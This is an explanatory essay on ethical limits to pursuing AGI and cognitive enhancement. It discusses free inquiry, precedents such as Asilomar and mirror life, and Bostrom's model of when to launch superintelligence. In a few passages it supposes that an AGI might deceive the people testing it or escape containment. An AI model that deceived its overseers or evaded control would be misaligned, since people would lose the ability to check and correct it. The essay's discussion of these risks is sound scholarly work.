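# Ethical limits on pursuing artificial general intelligence and cognitive enhancement

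## What is being pursued and what an ethical limit is

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work a capable human can do. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several other companies are trying to build one. Some of the same companies and investors also fund neurotechnology, meaning devices and methods that measure or change the activity of the nervous system. They do so partly in the hope of cognitive enhancement, which means raising a healthy person's memory, attention, reasoning or learning beyond what that person would otherwise have. Both pursuits could bring great benefits, but critics think that pursuing them could still be wrong. Judging whether it is requires clear definitions, because people who disagree about AGI often have different systems in mind.

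### AGI, superintelligence and the state of AI

Researchers set different thresholds for AGI. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, set it at the median human level on most cognitive tasks. They add that the first AGI will already be superhuman at many things, since current models are. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, require the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They score models on ten broad abilities from the psychology of human intelligence, each weighted 10%. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%, and both scored zero on long-term memory storage. Those models are long out of date, but newer models' abilities are still uneven.

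Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, wants much more. *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces remarks from January 2026 in which he asks for every human cognitive capability, including those of an Einstein or a Mozart, and for physical skill as well.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects to nearly all such definitions. It argues that human cognition is not truly general, which makes it a poor yardstick for generality, and that a definition nobody can measure is hardly a definition. This is a problem for regulators who need a threshold to write into law. It matters less for the ethics, because most ethical arguments depend on what a system can do, and to whom, whether or not it counts as artificial general intelligence.

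A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all domains of interest. Genewein and colleagues set a higher bar, describing a system that would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spent ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and would finish perhaps ten times sooner. They think it unlikely that AI will stop near the human level, because software can run faster and be copied with everything it has learned, and these advantages grow with computing power. They also insist that a superintelligence would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful.

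As of December 2026, AI is superhuman at some tasks and unreliable at others. The feats that Genewein and colleagues list include a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can "blow up" in finite time under an outside force, the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and the discovery of nearly a thousand security holes in the Linux kernel, with draft patches. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) describes the gaps that Hassabis named in April: models do not keep learning from experience as people do, they lose track of long tasks, and they still make elementary mistakes. Executives at Nvidia and OpenAI have claimed that AGI is already here. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, called that premature in September, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must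 not outrun safety controls, FT reports*.

Legg said at the same time that he was still comfortable with a 50% chance of "minimal" AGI by 2028. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* explains that he means an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. He expects full AGI, which would also cover feats such as developing new scientific theories, three to six years later. Hassabis said in December 2025 that AGI was five to ten years away, and in October 2026 that it was two to three years away. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in June that AGI will not come this decade.

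Some of this spread comes from differing definitions, since Legg's minimal AGI is a far easier target than a machine that invents new physics. But definitions don't explain why Hassabis cut his own estimate by more than half in under a year while keeping a demanding one. Part of the background is growth in effective computing power, which Genewein and colleagues put at roughly tenfold a year by multiplying yearly gains of about 1.5 times from better hardware, 2.5 times from investment and 3 times from better algorithms. Three more years at that rate would bring a thousandfold increase, but nobody knows how much ability that would add. The people with the shortest forecasts are also not neutral. Hassabis has acknowledged that he uses some of his urgent language to make governments and the public pay attention.

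### Cognitive enhancement

Cognitive enhancement, in its broadest sense, is old and ordinary. In *Smart Policy*, Bostrom and Roache (2009) count education, caffeine, meditation and the World Wide Web as examples, and observe that hardly anyone objects to these. The moral concerns are about unconventional means, four of which are relevant here.

Doctors prescribe drugs such as methylphenidate (Ritalin) and modafinil for attention and sleep disorders, but some healthy people also take them to concentrate longer. *Cognitive gene enhancements and the capitalist meritocracy* cites estimates ranging from 2% to 45.6% across samples, which is too wide a range to show how common this use is. Brain stimulation alters the firing of neurons, either from outside, with a weak current through electrodes on the scalp or a magnetic coil held against it, or from inside, with electrodes surgically implanted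 deep in the brain. A brain-computer interface (BCI) links the brain directly to a computer, with or without surgery, so that software can interpret brain activity and, in some designs, send signals back. Genetic selection means testing several embryos and choosing the one with the highest ability predicted from its genes.

Embryo selection fits the definition of enhancement awkwardly, because choosing one embryo over another changes which child is born and does not improve anyone's memory. The parents' aim is the same, so it still belongs in the debate, but arguments about harm or benefit to the person enhanced may fail when applied to embryo selection.

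The line between treatment and enhancement is harder to draw. Cinel, Valeriani and Poli (2019) note in *Neurotechnologies for Human Cognitive Augmentation* that people disagree about whether restoring a function lost to illness or injury counts as enhancement. Under the definition used here it does not, because the person has to be healthy. An implant that lets a man with paralysis move a cursor by thought is therefore treatment, but the same implant would be enhancement for a healthy student who wanted it to learn faster. Bostrom and Roache point to cases that will blur the line, such as keeping a youthful memory into old age. For now, the biomedical gains in healthy people are modest. Only about a hundred people worldwide have received an implanted BCI, all in clinical trials, and at least 21 of them have a device from Elon Musk's company Neuralink, according to Infobae's *Exingeniero de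 Neuralink lanzó startup que compite con empresas de chips cerebrales* (2026).

### Why the two pursuits belong together

Artificial general intelligence and cognitive enhancement both aim at more intelligence, the first in machines and the second in people, and some of their backers see them as a single project. Elon Musk presents Neuralink as a way for humans to keep pace with superintelligent AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's programme to build superintelligence, wants to put off having children until an implant can augment their minds. A Bloomberg Opinion column in Mint describes both plans as technically plausible but unethical, especially where children are concerned.

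AI companies and their investors also fund brain-computer interface (BCI) companies. In January 2026 OpenAI invested in Merge Labs, a BCI company that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded in a personal capacity. OpenAI's announcement, *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), gives one reason for the investment: BCIs will offer a "natural, human-centered way for anyone to seamlessly interact with AI." The venture firm General Catalyst has backed both the AI company Anthropic and Bridge Neurotech, a rival of Merge. Peter Thiel's Founders Fund, an early supporter of Neuralink, joined OpenAI's startup fund in financing Coherence Neuro in October, according to TecnoAndroid's *Coherence Neuro*.

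This is easy to overstate, because Coherence is developing an implant to detect and treat brain tumours, which is medicine by anyone's definition. Neurotechnology also involves far less money than AGI. It drew $2.3 billion in venture capital worldwide in 2025, eight times the figure of a decade earlier, while the figure for AGI in the Mint column is in the trillions.

There is also a large moral difference between the two, because an adult can refuse an implant that would go into their own head, but nobody can opt out of living in a world that contains AGI.

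### Four reasons for going ahead

Defenders of both pursuits appeal to the same four motives, often together. Curiosity is the desire to know. Productivity here means benefit to society, such as cures, cheaper goods and useful discoveries. Profit is benefit to the developer. Power is advantage over others, whether companies, states or classmates.

Curiosity, productivity, profit and power differ in how a developer with each motive should react if a rival laboratory succeeds first, publishes everything and gives the benefits away. A developer moved by curiosity should be content, or nearly so, because the answer is now there to read. One moved by productivity should be delighted, because patients get their cures whoever made them. One who wanted profit has lost because none of the money arrives, and one who wanted power has lost because everybody now has the same thing. Profit differs from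 power because two firms can both grow rich in one market, but they cannot both be ahead of each other. Curiosity differs from productivity when knowledge has no use. A proof that changes nothing outside mathematics completely satisfies curiosity but does nothing for productivity.

People's actual motives are mixed. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) quotes Hassabis's slogan, "Step one, solve intelligence. Step two, solve everything else," alongside his wish to apply AGI to physics first, which is mostly curiosity. He is talking about productivity when he compares AGI to ten times the industrial revolution at ten times the speed in The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*. Ben Woodington, the chief executive of Coherence, combines productivity with profit: he expects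 brain data to help improve treatments and says AI companies also think the data will prove valuable. The clearest example of power as a motive is a venture capitalist in the Mint column, who thinks the true advantage of AI would come from plugging it into your own mind and becoming the smartest person in the room, an advantage that would disappear if everyone in the room did the same. Musk's wish to keep pace is a defensive form of the same motive, since it also concerns where one stands relative to someone or something else.

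The distinction matters because the drives do not all justify risk equally. A benefit to society can weigh against a risk to society, but it is much less clear that a benefit to the developer can weigh against a risk that other people carry.

### Forms an ethical limit can take

An ethical limit is a condition under which pursuing a technology is wrong even though it promises benefits. It need not be a law, and many laws are not based on one. People who agree that there should be a limit often disagree about what form it should take.

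An absolute ban applies whatever the benefits, and no condition can lift it. One example would be a rule that nobody may ever put an enhancement implant into a healthy child.

A moratorium halts an activity until stated conditions are met, so it amounts to a ban if the conditions are impossible to meet. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed in the US Congress in 2026, is a moratorium despite its title, since it would stop development until a new federal department exists to oversee it.

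A ceiling on risk permits the activity as long as the danger stays below some level. For enhancement, Bostrom and Roache suggest allowing any intervention no riskier than things society already lets people do for fun, such as mountain climbing or horse riding, with warning labels where necessary. The comparison works because climbers mostly endanger themselves, so it gives little guidance on risks to bystanders.

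A duty of procedure requires certain steps before anyone goes ahead, without setting an acceptable level of risk. Bostrom and Roache's example is an enhancement licence, which people would obtain by showing that they understand a risky procedure and can handle it responsibly. They acknowledge that a demanding test would shut out people of low cognitive ability, who may have the most to gain.

Last, some rights may not be traded away. If people have a right not to have their brains altered without consent, no amount of benefit to others could justify violating it. Rights can also limit people who want to forbid enhancement. Bostrom and Roache find the case for a negative right to cognitive enhancement very strong. Such a right would bar others from interfering but would not require the state to pay.

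### The 5% laboratory

An invented case tests most of these ideas at once. A laboratory is about to build its next AI system. Its leaders have looked at the evidence honestly and believe there is a 5% chance that the system will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. They also believe there is a large chance that it will lead to cures for major diseases, including cancer and dementia. All four drives are present. The scientists want to see what the system can do, the doctors they work with want the cures, the investors want a return, and the leaders want to be first.

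If the catastrophe is extinction, a 5% chance of it in a world of about 8.2 billion people means about 410 million expected deaths. That figure is an average of two outcomes, one in which everyone dies and one in which nobody does, and it leaves out everyone who would have been born later. A volunteer who accepts a 5% chance of dying from an experimental brain implant faces the same percentage, but has agreed to the operation and puts nobody else at risk.

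The case specifies the laboratory's beliefs, but not whether a competitor would build the same system a year later, whether waiting would lower the 5% figure, or whether outsiders with the same evidence would put it at 0.5% or 50%.

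## Curiosity and the freedom to do research

Someone who builds AGI out of curiosity does not need to promise cures or profits. They can appeal to a freedom that scientists have claimed for centuries, to investigate whatever they find interesting. The argument for it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Knowledge is good in itself.
2. Free inquiry is the best way to gain it.
3. Harm comes from how people use knowledge, not from their having it.
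4. Therefore limits belong on uses and not on research.

If this is right, a laboratory may build AGI to see whether it can, and society should regulate only what people then do with it. Laws that exempt research rely on the same distinction between research and use.

In *Unacceptable Images*, the opening chapter of *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), the philosopher Philip Kitcher calls people who hold this view the "scientific faithful". Even they accept one limit on research itself, which is that experiments must not violate anyone's rights. They agree that it would be monstrous to breed children and rear them in controlled environments to separate the effects of nature and nurture, however much scientists learned from it.

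### Testing the premises

Few people deny that knowledge is good in itself. Curiosity is therefore some reason to do research, but other interests can outweigh it. American politicians declined to pay for the superconducting supercollider, a giant machine for finding the Higgs boson, because they thought other needs were more urgent. They could still have believed that the Higgs boson was worth knowing about. Kitcher adds that scientists look only for significant truths, and that what counts as significant depends on human interests, including practical ones.

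The usual defence of free inquiry comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*. Mill argued that accepted opinion may be wrong, that a mistaken opinion may contain part of the truth, and that beliefs nobody challenges turn into prejudices and lose their meaning. Kitcher points out that Mill was mainly concerned with the opinions by which people shape their lives, and had centuries of religious conflict in mind. Mill's reasons strongly support the freedom to argue about AGI but give much less support to the freedom to run any particular experiment, just as the freedom to publish any opinion about smallpox doesn't include the freedom to grow the virus at home.

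Most knowledge does harm only through its use, but there are exceptions. Kitcher imagines research showing that a certain mixture of broccoli, bananas and bluefish explodes with more force than the Hiroshima bomb. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, uses the term "recipe for ruin" for such a discovery, meaning simple instructions, cheap to follow, that would let a small group do catastrophic damage. Once somebody published the instructions, limiting their use would mean policing every kitchen in the world. Nobody knows of a recipe for ruin today. Nielsen expects scientists will eventually find one if discovery continues under present institutions, and thinks AI would speed this up, but he offers this as opinion, not proof.

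Kitcher doesn't think scientists can leave responsibility for applications to other people just because their own interest is in pure research. They also have to be justified in ignoring the applications, which depends on how remote those are. He thinks physicists working on string theory probably are justified. Someone who trains AI models at a company that sells them is not, because the applications aren't remote.

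### When making the thing is the experiment

The conclusion that limits belong on uses assumes that research comes first and use comes later, but with AGI there may be no gap between them. A laboratory that wants to know whether a design will become generally intelligent with enough computing power has to train the system and test it, because no theory can yet settle the question. If the system turns out to be generally intelligent, AGI exists before anybody has decided what to use it for. It might deceive the people testing it, a thief might copy it, or the laboratory's owners might exploit it in secret. Rules about permitted uses would do little against the first two dangers, and would work against the third only if someone outside the laboratory knew that the system existed.

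Brain implants raise the same problem on a smaller scale. Testing whether an implant improves a healthy person's memory requires a surgeon to put one in that person's brain. The result of the experiment is a change to their brain, either an enhancement or an injury.

Defenders of scientific freedom already accept that experiments must not violate people's rights, which makes this objection stronger. If a training run could kill people who never agreed to it, someone can object to that method of research and still believe that no truth is off limits.

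A defender of the research could answer that testing a technology is still not the same as using it. Testing a hydrogen bomb on an empty Pacific reef, as the United States did, is very different from dropping it on a city. Likewise, a model on a sealed computer exists but is not yet doing anything in the world. This is a fair point, but it depends on the containment working. In March 1954 an American test bomb exploded with about two and a half times the predicted force, and fallout sickened people on inhabited atolls. An AGI could be harder to contain, because it might be able to work out how to escape.

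A better reply is that most of the work leading to AGI is ordinary science. People who design faster chips, study how neurons store memories or improve the statistics of learning are not running dangerous experiments, and their results have many other uses. The mathematician John von Neumann wrote in a 1955 essay, quoted by Nielsen, that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that "it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". A rule against everything that might contribute to AGI would stop a large part of computer science and some of neuroscience.

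That is a good defence of the early work, but not of the last step. Kitcher describes a chain of researchers running from an embryologist who only wants to understand development to a breeder who only wants a better pig, with every mixture of motives in between. The chain has no sharp boundary, but its two ends clearly differ. Similarly, nobody can say exactly where studying learning algorithms becomes building AGI, but a company that trains its largest model yet in the hope of reaching AGI is clearly at the far end.

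### "Technically sweet"

Limiting only the use of research, and not the research itself, requires people to be willing to set those limits once the research has succeeded. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, gave a reason to doubt that they will be. On 13 April 1954, at a government hearing into whether he was a security risk, he testified that people who see something "technically sweet" go ahead with it, and argue about what to do with it only once they have succeeded (transcript in Polenberg 2002, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*).

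In October 1949 a committee chaired by Oppenheimer advised the government against an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb. Explaining his record later, he testified that the members' real objection was that they did not like the weapon, not that it couldn't be made. Two of them, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wrote that even the knowledge of how to construct it would endanger humanity. By early 1951 physicists had much better ideas about the design. Oppenheimer said he could not easily imagine the committee's report having the same tone if its members had known in 1949 what they knew by 1951. He also recalled that the committee never mentioned the moral issues again in its later reports on the weapon.

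It is hard to tell whether he was defending this pattern or only admitting to it. His explanation also went beyond technical sweetness, since he said that if the committee had known more in 1949, it would have been convinced that keeping the weapon from the Soviet Union was almost hopeless.

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, also felt drawn to research he thought would be misused. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) reports that Hinton told the philosopher Nick Bostrom at the Royal Society that political systems would use AI to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he did the research, Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, "but the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet." At the time he expected human-level AI no sooner than 2070, which may have made the answer easier to give.

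Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He used to paraphrase Oppenheimer when people asked how he could work on something potentially dangerous, but he no longer does, according to a *New York Times* article from that month, reprinted in The San Juan Daily Star. In the same *New York Times* interview, quoted in Fortune (2023), he said he consoled himself with the thought that somebody else would have done the work anyway.

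The remarks of these two famous scientists are a reason against leaving every decision until after the discovery, because by then the people who understand the technology best will want to build on their success. Two people's remarks don't show what researchers in general think, however, and a bad motive would not make the research wrong.

### Kitcher's case for refraining

Kitcher argues that some research is wrong even when the experiments themselves hurt nobody. His example is research into whether a disadvantaged group is naturally less suited to some desirable role, such as whether women are by nature less fit for demanding careers. He supposes that the following conditions hold:

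- If people take the evidence to support the claim, old prejudices partly return and the group's lives get worse. If they take it to refute the claim, almost nothing improves.
- The evidence will probably be indecisive, so that a careful judge would give the claim a probability of about 0.5.
- Because of existing bias, most people will treat that same evidence as making the claim nearly certain.

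Under these conditions, the group stands to lose a good deal from the research and gain nothing. Kitcher adds the moral premise that nobody should undertake a project they can expect to harm people who are already worse off than others, and concludes that scientists should not do the research. He also argues that if the most important freedom is, as Mill held, to choose and pursue one's own idea of a good life, then Mill's principle does not protect research that takes this freedom from some people.

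One objection is that people could have used the same reasoning to stop Galileo or Darwin. Kitcher replies that Galileo and Darwin contradicted what nearly everyone around them believed, so people were biased against their conclusions. Modern researchers into racial differences, he says, contradict official opinion but agree with what many people privately think. Another objection is that a society that makes exceptions to free inquiry will make too many. Kitcher answers that research should be abandoned only when the harm is clear.

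Other philosophers dispute his premises. *Contemporary Nativism, Scientific Texture, and the Moral Limits of Free Inquiry* argues that several of them are unconvincing. *Two Millian Arguments* draws on the philosopher Helen Longino, who thinks open criticism allows a scientific community to overcome its biases. On this view, critics can expose flaws in bad research and reject its conclusions, so there is no need to limit anyone's freedom.

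Kitcher opposes a legal ban on such research. He expects that a ban would convince people that the authorities were hiding an unpleasant truth, and so strengthen the prejudice it was supposed to weaken. He suspects that withdrawing public money would have the same effect. He also doubts that scientists' own consciences would restrain them, because those most attracted to the research are the least likely to accept his premises.

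AGI differs from Kitcher's example, in which the harm comes through people's beliefs, so better arguments might prevent it and censorship might make it worse. An AGI that escaped control would be dangerous whatever anyone believed about it. Open criticism can correct a false theory of intelligence but cannot undo a catastrophe, and a ban on building a machine does not suggest that someone is hiding a fact. Kitcher's general point about fairness still applies to AGI, since a right to do research imposes burdens and it matters who bears them.

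### Joy's case for relinquishment

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, went further than Kitcher in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay in *Wired* in April 2000. He worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, which for him included intelligent machines. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large factories, but Joy thought that these newer technologies would eventually need little more than knowledge, so small groups could use them. Their products might also copy themselves, so the damage from one accident could keep growing. Joy did not believe that defences could keep up, so he concluded that humanity should give up the most dangerous technologies and limit the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge. He cited the American decision to give up biological weapons as a precedent.

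This argument challenges the idea that limits belong only on uses, and it is valid if the defences do fail. But it is too broad. Genetic engineering has produced medicines and vaccines as well as dangers, and anyone who wants to give up only the bad parts faces von Neumann's problem of separating the lions from the lambs. Nielsen takes a narrower position. He thinks that suppressing a branch of science is probably the only protection against a cheap recipe for something like a black hole on the Earth's surface, but that whether a discovery is ruinous often depends on which defences exist when it arrives. Governments gave up none of Joy's three fields, and the runaway replicators he feared have not appeared, although his warning was about the whole century and only twenty-six years have passed.

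### Recombinant DNA and mirror life

Biologists have twice held back from work many of them wanted to do. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking scientists to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different organisms. The group asked them not to give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, or to insert DNA from animal viruses, including ones that cause tumours. It feared that an altered strain might spread, because the bacterium most laboratories used was a relative of one that lives in the human gut.

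The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced it with precautions that were stricter for experiments with a higher estimated danger. The riskiest experiments stayed off limits. According to ORF Middle East, the resulting guidelines influenced the rules of the US National Institutes of Health and the biosafety levels that laboratories now use worldwide. The institutes issued their rules in 1976 and later relaxed them as the feared harms failed to appear. By 1982 patients could buy insulin made by modified bacteria. The absence of the feared harms does not by itself show whether the precautions worked or the danger was smaller than Berg's group thought.

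The second case is mirror life. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves, and living things overwhelmingly use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) recounts a December 2024 warning in the journal *Science*, from an international group of scientists, that such a bacterium could evade immune systems and cause disease in people, animals and plants. According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, several members of the group had seen mirror organisms as a long-term goal until their own analysis, set out in a 299-page report, changed their minds. They thought the ability to make one was at least a decade away.

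With mirror life, scientists gave up an ambition rather than a working programme. In July 2026, BBC Science Focus' *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea* reported no known attempt to make a mirror organism, although the EU, the US and China had funded related projects, some as recently as 2019. The restraint has no end date. Participants at a 2025 conference signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research "convincingly demonstrates that it would not pose severe risks", as quoted in The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments from scientists and funders, as a step towards government action.

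Official bodies followed in 2026. The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board called the risks of self-replicating mirror life "extraordinarily high" and those of mirror molecules low, according to the United Nations University's summary of its brief. UNESCO's bioethics committee asked for a global moratorium, but no binding global prohibition exists. In July the US government prohibited federal funding for creating mirror organisms, under ASPR's *Stopping High Risk Life Sciences Research Policy* (2026). CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance, notes that the policy does not ban privately funded work and that a complete ban would need new legislation.

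Some scientists doubt the danger of mirror cells. In BBC Science Focus, the biochemist David Perrin says that mirror versions of short protein fragments have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies, and that several common antibiotics should work on mirror cells. Nobody can fully settle the question without making the organism, but researchers can safely reduce the uncertainty by testing how immune systems react to mirror molecules.

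They also disagree about where to stop. A mirror-image version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins, might make useful drugs easier to manufacture, but it would also be a step toward making a mirror bacterium. Sebastian Oehm, who co-founded a company that works on mirror proteins, wants the limit set well before the point of danger, so that slightly exceeding it would not put the world at risk.

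AGI research resembles both cases in some respects. People in the field raised the alarm, an accident could harm people far outside the laboratory, and the full risk is hard to measure without building the system. Studying weaker AI models is a little like studying mirror molecules, because it gives evidence that may not hold for the finished system. Precautions can also be graded in AI, and in 2023 Anthropic modelled its safety levels on those for biological laboratories.

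AGI would be harder to give up than mirror bacteria. Oehm says that mirror molecules are very useful and not very dangerous, while mirror bacteria are dangerous and not very useful, so scientists can keep the molecules and give up the bacteria. With AGI, the same system is both valuable and dangerous. Berg's group asked a small field to wait a few months for experiments that it could later do safely. AGI developers are already competing and have investors to satisfy, and some of them expect to succeed within a few years. A ban on public funding would hardly affect them. AGI is also harder to define, because AI researchers still disagree about what would count as AGI, while biologists can say what a self-replicating mirror bacterium is.

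### Discoveries made by machines

Curiosity may also be a strange reason to want AGI, because AGI could make the discoveries itself. AI's Navier–Stokes proof of 2026 settled a question that mathematicians had worked on for decades, and someone who only wanted the answer can now read it.

Curiosity often includes a wish to understand, and a person can know that a theorem is true without seeing why. Kitcher describes Mill's ideal as someone who holds true beliefs and grasps the grounds for them. An AI proof can help people understand a theorem if mathematicians study it and work out why the argument succeeds, and the AI might even be a good teacher. But if AI produces proofs faster than people can absorb them, people will understand a smaller share of what has been proved.

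Hinton was drawn by the prospect of discovery, which is a different motive again. A mathematician who had hoped to be the first to settle that question about Navier–Stokes no longer can, however clear the proof is. AI may suggest better questions than people would have thought of, but a system that outperforms every mathematician would also tend to answer them first. Cognitive enhancement has less of this drawback. If it worked, a person with a better memory and sharper reasoning would still make the discovery and understand it, so curiosity may be a better reason for enhancing people than for building AGI.

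## Productivity and the cost of delay

The worry that machines will take discovery away from people does not weaken the productivity argument for AGI, because patients benefit from a cure whoever finds it, as long as it comes in time. The argument is also urgent, unlike the argument from curiosity. Bostrom notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that disease, ageing and other causes kill about 170,000 people every day. That is about 62 million a year. If greater intelligence would prevent most of those deaths, a laboratory that waits is allowing harm it could have stopped.

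For this to count against delay, AGI has to find the cures much sooner than people would without it, and the cures have to reach patients. A death that going faster would have prevented also has to weigh as much as a death caused by going too fast. Many people reject this last claim because they think killing is worse than failing to save. Someone who accepts it has to compare the 5% laboratory's risk with the deaths that delay would allow. The laboratory's gamble would cause about 410 million deaths on average, roughly as many as ordinary causes do in six and a half years. If a successful launch would end ordinary deaths, a seven-year delay would allow more deaths than the gamble would cause on average, even if the delay removed the risk completely.

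### Surgery or Russian roulette

Nick Bostrom became known for warning about existential risks, including the risk from AI, so his 2026 paper surprised many readers. He compares people alive today to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering surgery. He prefers this to the comparison with Russian roulette that opponents of AGI often make, because a roulette player can stay safe by refusing to play, while everyone alive today will die anyway. Without an operation, the patient may live for several more months, with a small but growing risk of dying each day. The operation carries a much larger risk of dying during surgery, but if it succeeds the patient gains many years of better health. Whether and when to operate depends on how much risk the patient can tolerate and whether a more skilful surgeon may soon be available.

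Bostrom then turns the analogy into a sum. He assumes that without superintelligence people alive today have 40 more years to live on average, since global life expectancy is about 73 and the median person is a little over 30. With superintelligence, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's risk of dying at the level of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, which is 0.05% to 0.08% a year. Someone who kept that risk for ever would live about another 1,400 years on average. Suppose the only choice is between launching superintelligence now and never launching it, and that launching has a chance x of killing everyone at once. Launching gives people more expected years of life if

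(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever x is below about 97%.

The general version allows for other lifespans and for changes in the quality of life. Let m₀ be a person's yearly chance of dying before AGI, and m₁ the chance after a successful launch. When such a chance stays constant, life expectancy is one divided by it, so here m₀ is 1/40 and m₁ is 1/1,400. Let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after. Launching at once gives people more quality-adjusted years if

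x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

The 97% threshold depends mostly on the assumed 1,400 years of life. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, with no change in quality, the threshold would fall to about 33%. If those 60 years were twice as good as life now, the threshold would be 67%, and if they were half as good, no risk would be worth taking. The quality weights must be positive, so the formula leaves out futures that are worse than death.

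A threshold of 33% is still far above 5%. For the laboratory with a 5% risk, launching is better than never launching as long as success would add a little over two years to the average remaining life. Counted this way, the case for accepting a 5% risk does not depend on anyone living to be 1,000.

The surgery analogy has two weaknesses. The first is consent, since a heart patient decides for himself but a laboratory would decide for everyone. The second is that the analogy treats each living person as the patient, rather than humanity. People die of old age, but humanity continues because they have children. A failed launch could end humanity as well as kill everyone now alive.

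### How long to wait

Never launching is not the only alternative to launching now. A laboratory can wait while researchers make the system safer, and Bostrom's timing model asks how long that is worth doing. A starting risk p₀ falls by the same fraction g each year, so that after t years it is p₀e^(−rt), where r = −ln(1 − g). Meanwhile people go on dying at the old rate. The launch date that gives people alive today the most expected years is

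t* = (1/r) × ln[ p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

and if the quantity in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time is now. The idea behind the formula is simple. About 2.5% of people die in each year of waiting, but less is lost by those deaths if the launch would probably have killed the same people anyway. At a risk of 5%, waiting therefore pays only while safety research removes more than about 2.3 percentage points of risk a year. At 50% it has to remove about 1.2 points, and at 80% only about 0.4. Putting different numbers into the formula gives these delays:

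| Yearly cut in the remaining risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Slow and fast safety progress can both favour an early launch. If research hardly reduces the risk, waiting gains little, and if it reduces the risk very quickly, only a short delay is needed. Long delays are best when the starting risk is high and safety progress is moderate. The laboratory with a 5% starting risk should launch immediately unless safety work would cut that risk by more than about 37% a year.

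The best launch date also depends on how much people value later years of life and how good life after AGI would be. If the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay in the basic model is eight months. The delay rises to 2.6 years if people value each year of life 3% less than the one before, because centuries of extra life then count for much less. But if life after AGI would also be twice as good as life now, the best choice at the same discount rate is to launch at once, because waiting postpones the better life.

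Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them. Bostrom allows for this by making each extra year worth slightly less than the one before, at a rate taken from studies in health economics. This makes the best delays longer, but not dramatically. It would lower the threshold in the first calculation only from 97% to about 93%.

The best launch date also differs between people. Those who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so self-interest alone should make them want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. A policy that gives extra weight to the worst off would therefore tend to move faster. One objection is that a seventy-year-old has had a full life and gains little from more. Bostrom answers that people dread frailty and loneliness, which superintelligence is supposed to cure. He cites a study of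 hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health.

Bostrom's practical advice comes from a more detailed model that separates the time before AGI exists from a deliberate pause afterwards. Until AGI exists, safety researchers can study only weaker systems. They can then test the AGI itself and use its abilities to help them, so he expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then diminishing returns. A month of waiting therefore improves safety most just after the system is ready. In many of his scenarios, the best policy is what he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching that point quickly and then pausing for some months or a few years before full deployment.

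The length of the pause should depend on test results. In one version of the model, nobody knows how dangerous the finished system is, and each test gives a rough indication. The best policy is to launch soon if the system keeps passing and hold back if it keeps failing. Bostrom points out that this works only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results, and Oppenheimer's testimony gives some reason to doubt that they would be. The burst of safety progress is also an assumption, and without it there is much less reason to hurry to build the system.

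Bostrom doesn't present any of this as a policy. He lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. For example, a pause that came too early might discredit later ones, one that exempted national security might push the work into military programmes, and a short moratorium might become permanent. He does not estimate how likely these harms are.

### People who exist and people who might

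Everything so far assumes a person-affecting view, on which an act is better or worse only through its effects on people who exist or will exist anyway. In practice, Bostrom counts only people alive today. An impersonal view also counts the good of possible future people, including those who will exist only if we act in a certain way. An earlier paper, *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003), focused on the impersonal view and reached a very different conclusion about delay.

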